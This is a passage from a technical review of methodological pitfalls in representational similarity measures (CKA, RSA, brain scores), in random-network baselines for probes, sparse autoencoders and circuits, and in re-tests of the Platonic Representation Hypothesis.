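| fMRI in the right order | Slightly above shuffled | Small but positive |
| MEG in the right order | Same as shuffled | About 0 |

An analyst who used ordinary CKA without the shuffled control would conclude that both networks resemble V1, and that deeper layers resemble it more.

Shuffled recordings behaved differently from random numbers, even when Murphy and colleagues gave the random numbers each voxel's mean and standard deviation. They suggest that ordinary CKA partly detects a general pattern typical of neural responses. A simpler explanation is that voxels are correlated with one another, which gives real recordings a lower participation ratio, and therefore a lower chance level, than independent random numbers. Matching means and standard deviations leaves the random voxels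 independent, so it barely changes their chance level. Scores for the shuffled recordings would rise across layers if the variance in deeper layers spread over more directions.

Brain regions also differ in size. V1 had 997 voxels on average and the left fusiform face area had 112. If both contained only noise, V1 would score about twice as high against any layer. The problem is worse for MEG when the analyst treats each time point as a separate set of columns. At 200 measurements per second, half a second of data from 39 sensors gives 3,900 columns, and the chance level is nearly six times that for a single time point.

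Debiased CKA recovered a pattern from earlier studies, in which early visual areas match early layers and later areas match deeper ones. Murphy and colleagues also shuffled a growing share of the images. V1's scores with early layers fell steadily, while the scores of a scene-selective region that showed no alignment under debiased CKA did not change.

They suspect that the debiased fMRI scores were small because there were only 720 images. But the average of debiased CKA depends little on the number of images, and with 720 images, scores for unrelated data would vary by only about 0.002 around 0. Measurement noise or a weak resemblance seems a more likely cause. For MEG, they expect that preprocessing that improves the signal-to-noise ratio would make an alignment easier to detect.

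### Why recording few neurons lowers CKA

To see why a small sample of neurons lowers even debiased CKA, suppose every neuron's responses have variance 1. When we compare a population with itself, as CKA's denominator does, HSIC is proportional to the average squared correlation over all pairs of neurons. This average is 1/γ, where γ is the population's participation ratio.

A sample of N neurons has N² pairs, counting both orders, and N of these pair a neuron with itself. Those self-pairs have a squared correlation of exactly 1, so the sample average is

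$$\frac{1}{N}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{1}{\gamma}=\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(1+\frac{\gamma-1}{N}\right)$$

Self-pairs hardly matter in a population of millions, but they can dominate a sample of 100. CKA's numerator pairs neurons in one system with neurons in the other, so it contains no self-pairs and is correct on average. The denominator is too large, which makes the score too low. Chun and colleagues give the result for two samples of N₁ and N₂ neurons:

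$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{deb}}]\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_1-1}{N_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_2-1}{N_2}\right)}}$$

The next table applies this formula to systems with identical geometry, whose true CKA is 1. The formula includes no factor for a fully observed network layer.

| Neurons recorded | Two recordings, γ = 10 | Recording and full layer, γ = 10 | Two recordings, γ = 100 | Recording and full layer, γ = 100 |
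|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Ordinary CKA has both biases at once. Chun and colleagues simulated two populations with the same geometry, spread evenly over 300 dimensions. With 200 neurons from each population and 200 inputs, their formulas give about 0.40 for debiased CKA and 0.62 for ordinary CKA. Two unrelated populations of this kind would have an ordinary CKA of about 0.38, so nearly the whole range from no similarity to perfect similarity would span only about 0.24.

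Chun and colleagues also respond to the earlier noise simulation by Murphy and colleagues, in which debiased CKA stayed near 0 however many columns the table had. It stayed there because debiased CKA corrects for the number of inputs, but the score still depends on the number of neurons. Having too few neurons shrinks the score by a factor, which leaves a true score of 0 unchanged, so the simulation could not show this dependence.

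### Leaving out self-pairs

The correction removes the self-pairs from the denominator. If x_α is the column for neuron α, and HSIC_u is the unbiased estimate used in debiased CKA, then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_c(X,X)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}\mathrm{HSIC}_u\big(x_\alpha x_\alpha^{\top},\,x_\beta x_\beta^{\top}\big)$$

The numerator becomes the average of HSIC_u over all pairs of neurons, with one neuron from each system. This is equivalent to the longer formula that Chun and colleagues give. Their estimate of CKA still has a small bias because it is a ratio. With very few neurons, it can also exceed 1, or fail if sampling error makes a denominator term negative.

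The correction was tested on recordings from two monkeys with 1,046 and 960 electrodes in V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which process visual information in that order. When one region's electrodes are split into two random groups, the true CKA between the groups is 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA both fell well short of 1 and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the corrected estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

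Between the two monkeys, corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. The best-matching layers of ResNet18 and CORnet-S also scored lower against IT than against V1, by a similar factor. Relative to the between-monkey scores, the networks did about equally well in all three regions. For V4 and IT, the uncorrected scores were still rising when the analysis included every electrode.

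Part of the decline from V1 to IT could come from noise. Noise confined to one electrode inflates only the self-pairs, so the correction removes it, but noise that electrodes share remains. In 30 repeated presentations of 100 images, IT's responses were much less consistent between trials than those of V1 and V4. (The same neurons appear on both sides of such a comparison, so the numerator has self-pairs too and needs the same correction.)

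A score that is too low can also lead to a false finding. Chun and colleagues compared a brain region's responses to different categories of object, where a low CKA suggests that the region separates the categories. Debiased CKA was low for V1, which suggested that V1 separates them. The corrected score was near 1, consistent with the view that V1 responds to simple visual features rather than meaning.

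### Eigenvectors that mix in small samples

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) explains the loss through the eigenvectors of the table of dot products. Each eigenvector is a pattern over the inputs, such as one that is high for animals and low for tools. CKA is a weighted sum of the squared overlaps between the two systems' patterns, with the most weight on the patterns that carry the most variance.

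With few neurons, the strongest patterns in the sample still resemble those of the population, but weaker ones become mixtures of many population patterns, an effect Kang and colleagues call delocalization. In the simplest case, one pattern is strong and the rest are equally weak. If the strong pattern's strength is below a sharp threshold, which depends on the ratio of inputs to neurons, the sample's estimate of that pattern has almost no overlap with the real one.

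If the network is fully observed, the average overlaps satisfy

$$M=Q\,\tilde M$$

where M holds the overlaps between the recorded neurons' patterns and the network's, and M̃ holds those for the whole population. The matrix Q describes the mixing, and its entry in row i and column j is the average squared overlap between the sample's i-th pattern and the population's j-th. With enough neurons, Q approaches the identity matrix.

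To recover M̃, Kang and colleagues assume that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law and estimate its exponent from the recorded eigenvalues. They then use random-matrix theory to calculate Q. They cannot simply invert Q unless there are far more neurons than inputs, so they search for the M̃ with entries between 0 and 1 that best reproduces M. This recovers only the leading patterns, but these patterns contribute most to CKA and to a truncated canonical correlation.

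In synthetic data with a true similarity of 1, the method gave estimates close to 1 from about 20 neurons. Without the correction, how far CKA falls below 1 depends on the eigenvalue spectrum. For 200 inputs and eigenvalues proportional to i^−1.2, a spectrum that Kang and colleagues use in several examples, γ is about 11 and uncorrected CKA with 20 neurons would be about 0.8. They also applied the method to 20 of 103 neurons recorded in V2, a visual area next to V1. It raised the estimated similarity for the models they tested, but the true values are unknown.

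Kang and colleagues warn that sampling can reverse a ranking of models. In their example, model 1 shares the brain's three strongest patterns and model 2 shares the next three. Model 2 has the higher canonical correlation with the full population, but it falls behind when only 30 neurons are sampled, because weaker patterns mix more. CKA should be less vulnerable because, under Chun and colleagues' formula, every fully observed model loses the same proportion of its CKA with a given recording, so the order stays the same on average. Rankings of brain regions are less reliable, since regions differ in both participation ratio and number of neurons.

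### Which corrections a comparison needs

Every comparison based on a sample of inputs needs the input correction. The neuron correction is needed only for systems in which the analyst observes a sample of the units, so a comparison between two complete network layers does not need it, and a comparison between a complete layer and a brain recording needs it only for the recording.

Applying the correction to a complete layer would create a new error, because the layer's self-pairs are a real part of its geometry. For 64 units with equal variance and a participation ratio of 30, leaving out the self-pairs would raise CKA by about 36%. The correction makes sense for artificial networks if an analyst saves a random subset of units to reduce memory use but wants to know about the whole layer.

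Voxels are a harder case because they aren't a random sample of neurons. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show that averaging neurons into voxels exaggerates differences in a region's overall activity and shrinks all other differences. If each voxel drew on neurons at random, subtracting each pattern's mean across voxels would restore the correct geometry on average. But real voxels average neighbouring neurons, so signals with a fine spatial layout, such as the orientation of an edge in V1, cancel more than coarse ones, and correcting for the number of columns can't recover the lost signal.

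Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte also find that distances from randomly sampled neurons are correct on average, and that 50 neurons can be enough for a good correlation with the true distances. This is compatible with Chun and colleagues' result because individual distances still vary from sample to sample, which enlarges the denominator of any correlation between two sets of distances.

### Noise and timing in representational similarity analysis

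Measurement noise biases the distances in representational similarity analysis (RSA) upwards. Two identical patterns over d voxels, each with independent noise of variance σ², have an expected squared distance of 2dσ² instead of 0. If the shift is equal for every pair, it doesn't affect a rank correlation. But a condition with fewer trials has a noisier pattern, so it will appear too far from all the other conditions.

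Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The analyst measures each pattern in two separate scanning runs and multiplies the difference in one run by the difference in the other:

$$\hat d^{\,2}_{ij}=\big(x_i^{(1)}-x_j^{(1)}\big)\cdot\big(x_i^{(2)}-x_j^{(2)}\big)$$

Noise that is independent between runs averages out of the product. As with debiased CKA, some estimates for identical patterns will be negative.

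fMRI noise also creates false structure. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, show that the usual procedure, which estimates a pattern for each condition by regression and then compares the patterns, introduces similarities that come from the experiment's design. *BrainIAK*, a paper on a brain-imaging software package, explains the cause. Slow fluctuations unrelated to the task make nearby moments resemble each other, so conditions that occur close together appear similar.

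If two participants see the conditions in the same order, their similarity matrices can agree even when neither brain region represents the task. Shuffling the conditions would make this agreement look significant, because shuffling breaks the link between conditions and timing. Cai and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that reduces this bias. Comparing patterns only across runs also avoids it, if the noise is independent between runs.

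Neither remedy helps when the stimuli produce the agreement. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, constructed two systems that transform their inputs in very different ways, one according to the distance between inputs and the other according to the angle. The two systems' geometries were highly correlated for a dataset of birds and bicycles, where distance and angle happened to agree, but not for one of dogs and airplanes.

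### Brain scores that simple features can match

Many studies use regression instead of comparing geometries. They fit a weighted sum of a model's activations to each voxel's responses, then measure how well it predicts responses to new stimuli, which is called the brain score. Because the score depends on held-out data, it is vulnerable to leakage in the same way a probe is.

An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, an early language model, did best, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that prediction shapes language processing in the brain. But they assigned samples to training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could be in both.

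Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested whether timing alone could produce such scores. They built features with no information about language. Each sentence had its own column, which they blurred so that neighbouring sentences in a passage had similar features and sentences from different passages had nothing in common. In two fMRI experiments, with 384 and 243 sentences, these features predicted brain responses better than GPT2-XL did and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained.

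When Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages together when splitting the data, the timing features necessarily lost all their predictive power. The ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the layer scores under the two kinds of split. Leakage had therefore raised the scores and changed which layers looked most like the brain.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They also built a simple baseline from each stimulus's position in its passage, sentence or story and, for the fMRI data, the number of words. For the passages, they added GloVe word vectors, which ignore context. The table shows the share of the variance explained by GPT2-XL that the simple features also explained.

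| Recordings | Timing features, random splits | Simple baseline, whole passages, sentences or stories held out |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Electrodes on the brain, reading sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| fMRI, listening to stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With the better splits, and with each model using its best method of summarising activations over words, next-word prediction no longer correlated significantly with brain scores among models that use context. The choice of method also affected how models compared with each other. On the passages, models that read left to right had a significant advantage over models that read in both directions in 51.1% of comparisons when activations were taken from the last token, but in less than 10% with the other methods.

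These shares of over 80% may overstate how much of the brain score is an artefact. Sentences in one passage usually share a topic, so the timing features also capture some linguistic similarity, and position can vary with content. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that GPT2-XL's many features may put it at a disadvantage in small, noisy datasets.

Nastase (2025) reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews*, when it was titled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. Nastase agreed that random splits undermined core results of the 2021 study, but warned against extending the criticism to the whole field. Many other groups had held out continuous stretches of data, and two studies with more participants or more data per person had found the correlation with next-word prediction. Nastase also called the three datasets small and unusual, and pointed out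 that the preprint standardised its features over all the data before splitting it, which leaks information from the test data into training.

The published version standardises within the training data and limits its conclusions to the three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues found that only one of 28 studies of other datasets used random splits. They describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

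Other recent work finds that the relationship between language models and brains is real but hard to interpret. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, still found correlations with fMRI after reducing the number of dimensions, so having too many dimensions does not explain them. That check doesn't address timing or position. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Brain scores rose and fell across layers, but neither word surprisal nor layer dimensionality reproduced this pattern, which counts against prediction and compression as the main explanations.

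## Untrained networks and random features as baselines

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues designed their timing features by hand for each set of brain recordings. An untrained network is a more general baseline of the same kind, because its score includes whatever the inputs and the architecture produce without learning. A result can be well above every shuffled score and still be no higher than the untrained network's score.

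*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. Some voxels in the fish's brain scan seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. The newer paper reproduces this mistake with a fully randomized copy of BERT, an early language model. It correlates the principal components of each layer with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences and marks every correlation with p < 0.05. About 30 of the 600 combinations of layer and component would pass by chance.

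A correction for multiple comparisons removes these correlations, but it doesn't help when a randomized network gives a strong result for a real reason, as in the paper's probing experiments.

### What each kind of randomization keeps

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of blocks, each with attention heads and an MLP. An analyst can randomize all of these components or only some, and the choice determines which claim the baseline tests.

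| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score in the trained network supports |
|---|---|---|
| All weights randomized | Architecture, inputs and labels | Training contributed something |
| Blocks randomized, embeddings kept | The above and the learned embeddings | The trained blocks contributed something |
| One block reset | All other trained weights | That block contributed something |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training contributed something |
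| Random rotation of one layer | All distances and angles between inputs | The layer's individual units matter |

The rotation is unsuitable for most of the scores in the earlier sections. Linear CKA, canonical correlation and the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe do not change under rotation, so the null score would always equal the observed one. A rotation is useful for claims about single neurons, or for experiments that feed the rotated activations back into the network, whose later layers depend on the original axes.

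An analyst who scores several randomized copies can compute a p-value as in a permutation test, using the copies in place of shuffles. Twenty copies can give a p-value below 0.05. A single copy can't give one below 0.5, but it can show roughly how high the baseline is.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomized networks for each.

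The first task is to predict whether a film review is positive or negative. For 1,000 sentences, the analysis averages BERT's activations over all tokens and trains a linear probe on each layer, using ten-fold cross-validation. Every layer of the trained model does much better than guessing. But no layer is statistically distinguishable from the randomized copies at the 5% level, which means that at each layer at least five of the 100 copies did as well as the trained model. The trained model's advantage tends to grow in the later layers.

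Random weights do so well here because they still give each word its own vector. Ignoring word order, the average embedding of a sentence with L tokens is

$$\bar h=\sum_{w}\frac{c_w}{L}\,r_w$$

where c_w is the number of times word w occurs and r_w is its random vector. This is a linear function of the word counts, and a linear probe can predict sentiment fairly well from words like "terrible" and "wonderful". Random blocks blur this information without destroying it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, only that a probe on averaged activations is poor evidence that BERT has learned to represent it.

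The second task is to label each word's part of speech in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of annotated news text. Accuracy is highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Every layer does much better than always guessing the most common label, but only the middle layers do significantly better than the randomized copies, and by much smaller margins. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can get most labels right by recognising the word. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks deal with the same shortcut by randomizing the labels instead of the network.

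The third task repeats an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who probed language models for the coordinates of places. It uses Pythia-160m, a small open model. The probe is a regression that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. This time the 100 copies keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the blocks.

The embeddings alone predict location with an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowers this to about 0.38 by the last layer. Trained blocks leave slightly more readable information about location than random ones, and by the final layers the difference in R² is about 25 standard deviations of the random copies' scores. This can still be a small difference, because the copies' scores may hardly vary. If their standard deviation were 0.002, the difference in R² would be only 0.05.

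Random blocks make location harder to read, so a trained network could beat them just by preserving what the embeddings contain. To show that the trained blocks build a better map, the network must score above 0.45, not just above 0.38. The embeddings are also trained, so 0.45 is not a baseline for an untrained model. Randomizing the embeddings as well would provide that baseline, which would probably still be above 0 because nearby places often share parts of their names.

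### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs a network's activations and by whether its features are interpretable. To measure interpretability at scale, they show a language model the text that most strongly activates a feature and ask it to write an explanation. The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can use that explanation to recognise where the feature is active.

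In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, one with all weights redrawn at random, and one with all weights except the embeddings redrawn. The redrawn weights in each matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise each time it appeared, so that the token had no consistent representation.

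For each autoencoder, they scored 100 randomly chosen features. The noise control scored near chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained one, and in Pythia-6.9b their curves overlapped. In the smallest model the random versions did worse, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that auto-interpretability distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Reconstruction quality was also similar for trained and random networks.

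The redrawn networks resembled the trained network more closely than the model before training did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights, and the redrawn networks keep the trained size. An analyst who used only the model's initial weights as a baseline could therefore mistake an effect of weight size for an effect of learned structure.

The explanations can sound much more sophisticated than the features are. In one randomized version of Pythia-6.9b, a feature supposedly represented nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but its strongest examples were all of the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another feature supposedly represented tasks, responsibilities and jobs, but its strongest examples were all of the word "tasks".

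To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

where p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose with depth. In random networks it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. Entropy alone isn't a measure of quality, since the noise control had the highest values. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

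Heap and colleagues give two possible reasons why random networks have such interpretable features. One is that the inputs are already sparse combinations of many underlying features, and random layers preserve this. If an input is x = Dz + ε, where z is mostly zeros, the columns of D are feature directions and ε is noise, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

Random layers may preserve sparse structure already present in their inputs, producing the same sparse combination with new directions. They may also create sparse structure themselves. In toy experiments, the outputs of a random two-layer network were easier to reconstruct sparsely than its inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and don't say which matters more in transformers.

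They tested only Pythia models and mainly used one model to write and score explanations. They also don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Their result is that the average scores for the two are too similar to support a claim that the features reflect learned computation.

### Metrics that do separate trained from random networks

Other measures respond more clearly to training. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared autoencoders on Pythia-1B before and after training. Three of their tests use labelled concepts:

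- Sparse probing measures how well a few selected features predict a concept.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender. It deletes features related to the unwanted one and measures how much accuracy improves.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one concept and checks whether only that concept's probe gets worse.

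In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead measured the computation between features. They trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of an MLP and examined how many input features each output feature depends on. The paper shares three authors with the study of random Pythia models.

| Measure | Result for trained and random networks | Study |
|---|---|---|
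| Auto-interpretability | Similar, especially in larger models | Heap and colleagues |
| Auto-interpretability, different scoring task | Slightly higher for trained | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Sparse probing | Clearly higher for trained | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Spurious correlation removal | Clearly higher for trained | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Higher for random | Karvonen and colleagues |
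| Sparsity of dependence between features | Always higher for trained | Farnik and colleagues |

The reversed result for targeted probe perturbation probably reflects the probes' starting accuracy instead of the quality of the features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the score measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and that probes on a random network start from a much lower accuracy. They designed their metrics to compare autoencoders trained on the same model.

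Another check is whether a feature reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 that differed only in random seed. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.14, so chance can't explain why features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Deleting features that reappeared in nearly every run harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than deleting four times as many features that almost never reappeared. The larger number roughly compensates for how rarely the unstable features are active. Reproducibility alone doesn't show that a feature comes from the network's training, because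 an untrained network's activations also have structure that separate autoencoders could find.

### Random components inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder to test what the autoencoder's own training adds. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction. The researchers froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

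These versions have 73,728 features and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives explained variance for JumpReLU autoencoders with about 160 features active at a time. The second row gives scores for BatchTopK autoencoders on a causal editing test, which changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

| Score | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
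|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 to 0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

A fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.90 on auto-interpretability, where guessing scores 0.5, and one with its decoder held near its random start scored 0.88. The best single feature predicted a concept with 70% accuracy in both the fully trained autoencoder and one with a frozen random decoder.

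Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders is too strong for explained variance. The trained version leaves 15% of the variance unexplained and the mild baseline leaves 21%, which is 40% more error. With a fully frozen decoder or encoder, the error is almost three times as large.

The mild baseline is also less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so a feature that starts at right angles to some meaningful direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two unrelated directions in this layer would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The decoder can learn a good deal while satisfying the constraint, so its high scores don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones. The sparse probing result is stronger evidence against the metric because the decoder was frozen in that case.

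The network itself was still trained, and the frozen autoencoder's features respond to its activations. If the network separates positive from negative reviews along some direction, a few of the 73,728 features will probably respond differently to the two, whether or not they were fitted to that direction in training. A high probing score shows that the network contains the concept, but not that the autoencoder has isolated it.

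Korznikov and colleagues checked the decomposition directly in a simulation with known features. They generated 100-dimensional data from 3,200 feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, every type explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

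### Circuits and random subnetworks

For circuits, the closest equivalent to a random dictionary is a random subnetwork of the same trained model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used this baseline to test six published circuits. (They are a different group from the Shi and colleagues who studied CKA's chance level.) Two of the circuits were synthetic, in small transformers that researchers had programmed to carry out a known algorithm. The other four came from trained transformers:

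- The induction circuit continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function.
- The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to".
- The greater-than circuit completes a range of years with a later year.

The researchers used three strict tests of whether a circuit is ideal. First, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model on an example as to do worse. Second, once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be independent of the full model's, which they tested with HSIC and a permutation null. Third, the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. To test this, they added random paths to the circuit and measured how much the output changed when they removed a connection from one of those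 paths. They judged a connection in the original circuit unnecessary if removing it changed the output no more than that.

The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the second and third, the docstring circuit passed only the third, and the other two failed all three. Removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or 50% of those in the greater-than circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit reproduced the model.

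Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes unless the data contradict this. With few examples, almost any circuit might pass. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their first two tests miss departures from the ideal.

Two more lenient tests reverse this logic and check whether a circuit is better than random ones. The researchers compared each published circuit with 100 random circuits and required strong evidence that it would beat at least 90% of all such circuits. Under their binomial test, this meant beating at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The other two beat random circuits containing 30%. All four circuits are therefore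 far from arbitrary, though none is ideal.

The second lenient test compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing a random one of the same size. Removing any of the four published circuits did more damage than removing random circuits made from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, and so overlap with the published one, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one.

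For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit when the researchers replaced the removed activations with those from a similar prompt, but not when they set the activations to zero. A large effect from removing a circuit can therefore be partly an artefact of the replacement activations.

These tests can't show whether training was necessary for the finding, because all the random circuits come from the trained model. Testing that would require running the same circuit search on a randomized network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks.

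### A high baseline does not make the result false

A common reply to these experiments is that a random network preserves much of the structure in real text. It keeps different words apart and similar inputs fairly close together, so a probe that reads parts of speech from it is picking up real information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this for its own part-of-speech experiment, where layers that do no better than the null still contain the information. The quantity of interest is how much better the trained model does than the randomized ones.

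How much the increment over the untrained baseline matters depends on the claim. If a paper claims only that a layer contains part-of-speech information, finding the same information in an untrained network doesn't undermine it. But a claim that the model learned grammar, or that a certain layer computes it, has to rest on the increment rather than the raw accuracy.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) shows how this can change a comparison between models. It searches for concepts that a few raw dimensions of a language model can detect, and repeats the entire search on one randomized copy of each model, so the baseline includes any inflation from choosing the best dimensions. A score of 0.5 is chance.

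| Model | Trained | Random | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0.160 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.165 |

Mistral has the highest raw score, but Qwen has the largest increment. The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random layers, and suggests that the effect is stronger in Mistral because of its smaller vocabulary. In the random Mistral, 11 of 175 concepts reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 for a discoverable feature, while none did in the other two random models.

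The gain from training can also look too small when scores are near their maximum. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, probes on Pythia-1B's activations were 84% accurate before the model was trained and 94% accurate after. Training raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and removed more than 60% of the errors. Reporting both scores lets readers judge the gain by accuracy or by errors removed.

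A claim that two trained networks are similar should be judged against the similarity between two untrained networks. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead compares autoencoder features from a trained Pythia-70m with features from a randomized one. The SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and the paper concludes that the higher scores between trained models reflect what the models compute and not just the sparsity of text. But two untrained networks could resemble each other even if both differ greatly from a trained one. Tang and colleagues' fingerprinting experiment did compare untrained models with one another. By that baseline, training accounts for only a third of the debiased CKA between trained language models (0.23 of 0.69).

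## Re-testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of the world. They based this claim on similarities between language models and vision models. Two language models may resemble each other because they have similar architectures and read similar text, but this explains the similarity between a language model and a vision model less well. During 2026, several groups re-tested the hypothesis using many of the corrections described in the earlier sections.

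### The claim and the original scores

Huh and colleagues treat a photograph and its caption as two records of the same events. They argue that fewer representations work for a network that has to solve more tasks, and that a larger network is more likely to reach the best one. They therefore expect capable networks to develop similar representations, whatever kind of data they learn from.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that models that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark were more similar to one another. To compare vision models with language models, it used the highest mKNN score over all layer pairs, with 10 neighbours and 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. These scores rose roughly linearly with how well the language models predicted text. They also rose with the language models' results on HellaSwag, a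 test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The scores are low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) followed the same protocol in *Back into Plato's Cave* with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, and got a score of 0.135. This means the two models share an average of 1.35 of an input's 10 nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. When only the single nearest neighbour is compared, the score is 0.058, or about 60 times chance.

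Chance clearly doesn't produce these scores. But the hypothesis is that representations grow more similar as models become more capable, and that they are converging on a common one. The scores might rise with capability for some reason other than growing similarity, and an overlap of 13.5% might never develop into a common representation.

### Calibrated scores for 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same 1,024 pairs, using all 204 combinations of 12 language models and 17 vision models. The ratio of layer width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. At these ratios, chance CKA would be 0.16 to 0.89 for isotropic noise and lower for real layers. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so chance inflation alone could make measured similarity rise with capability.

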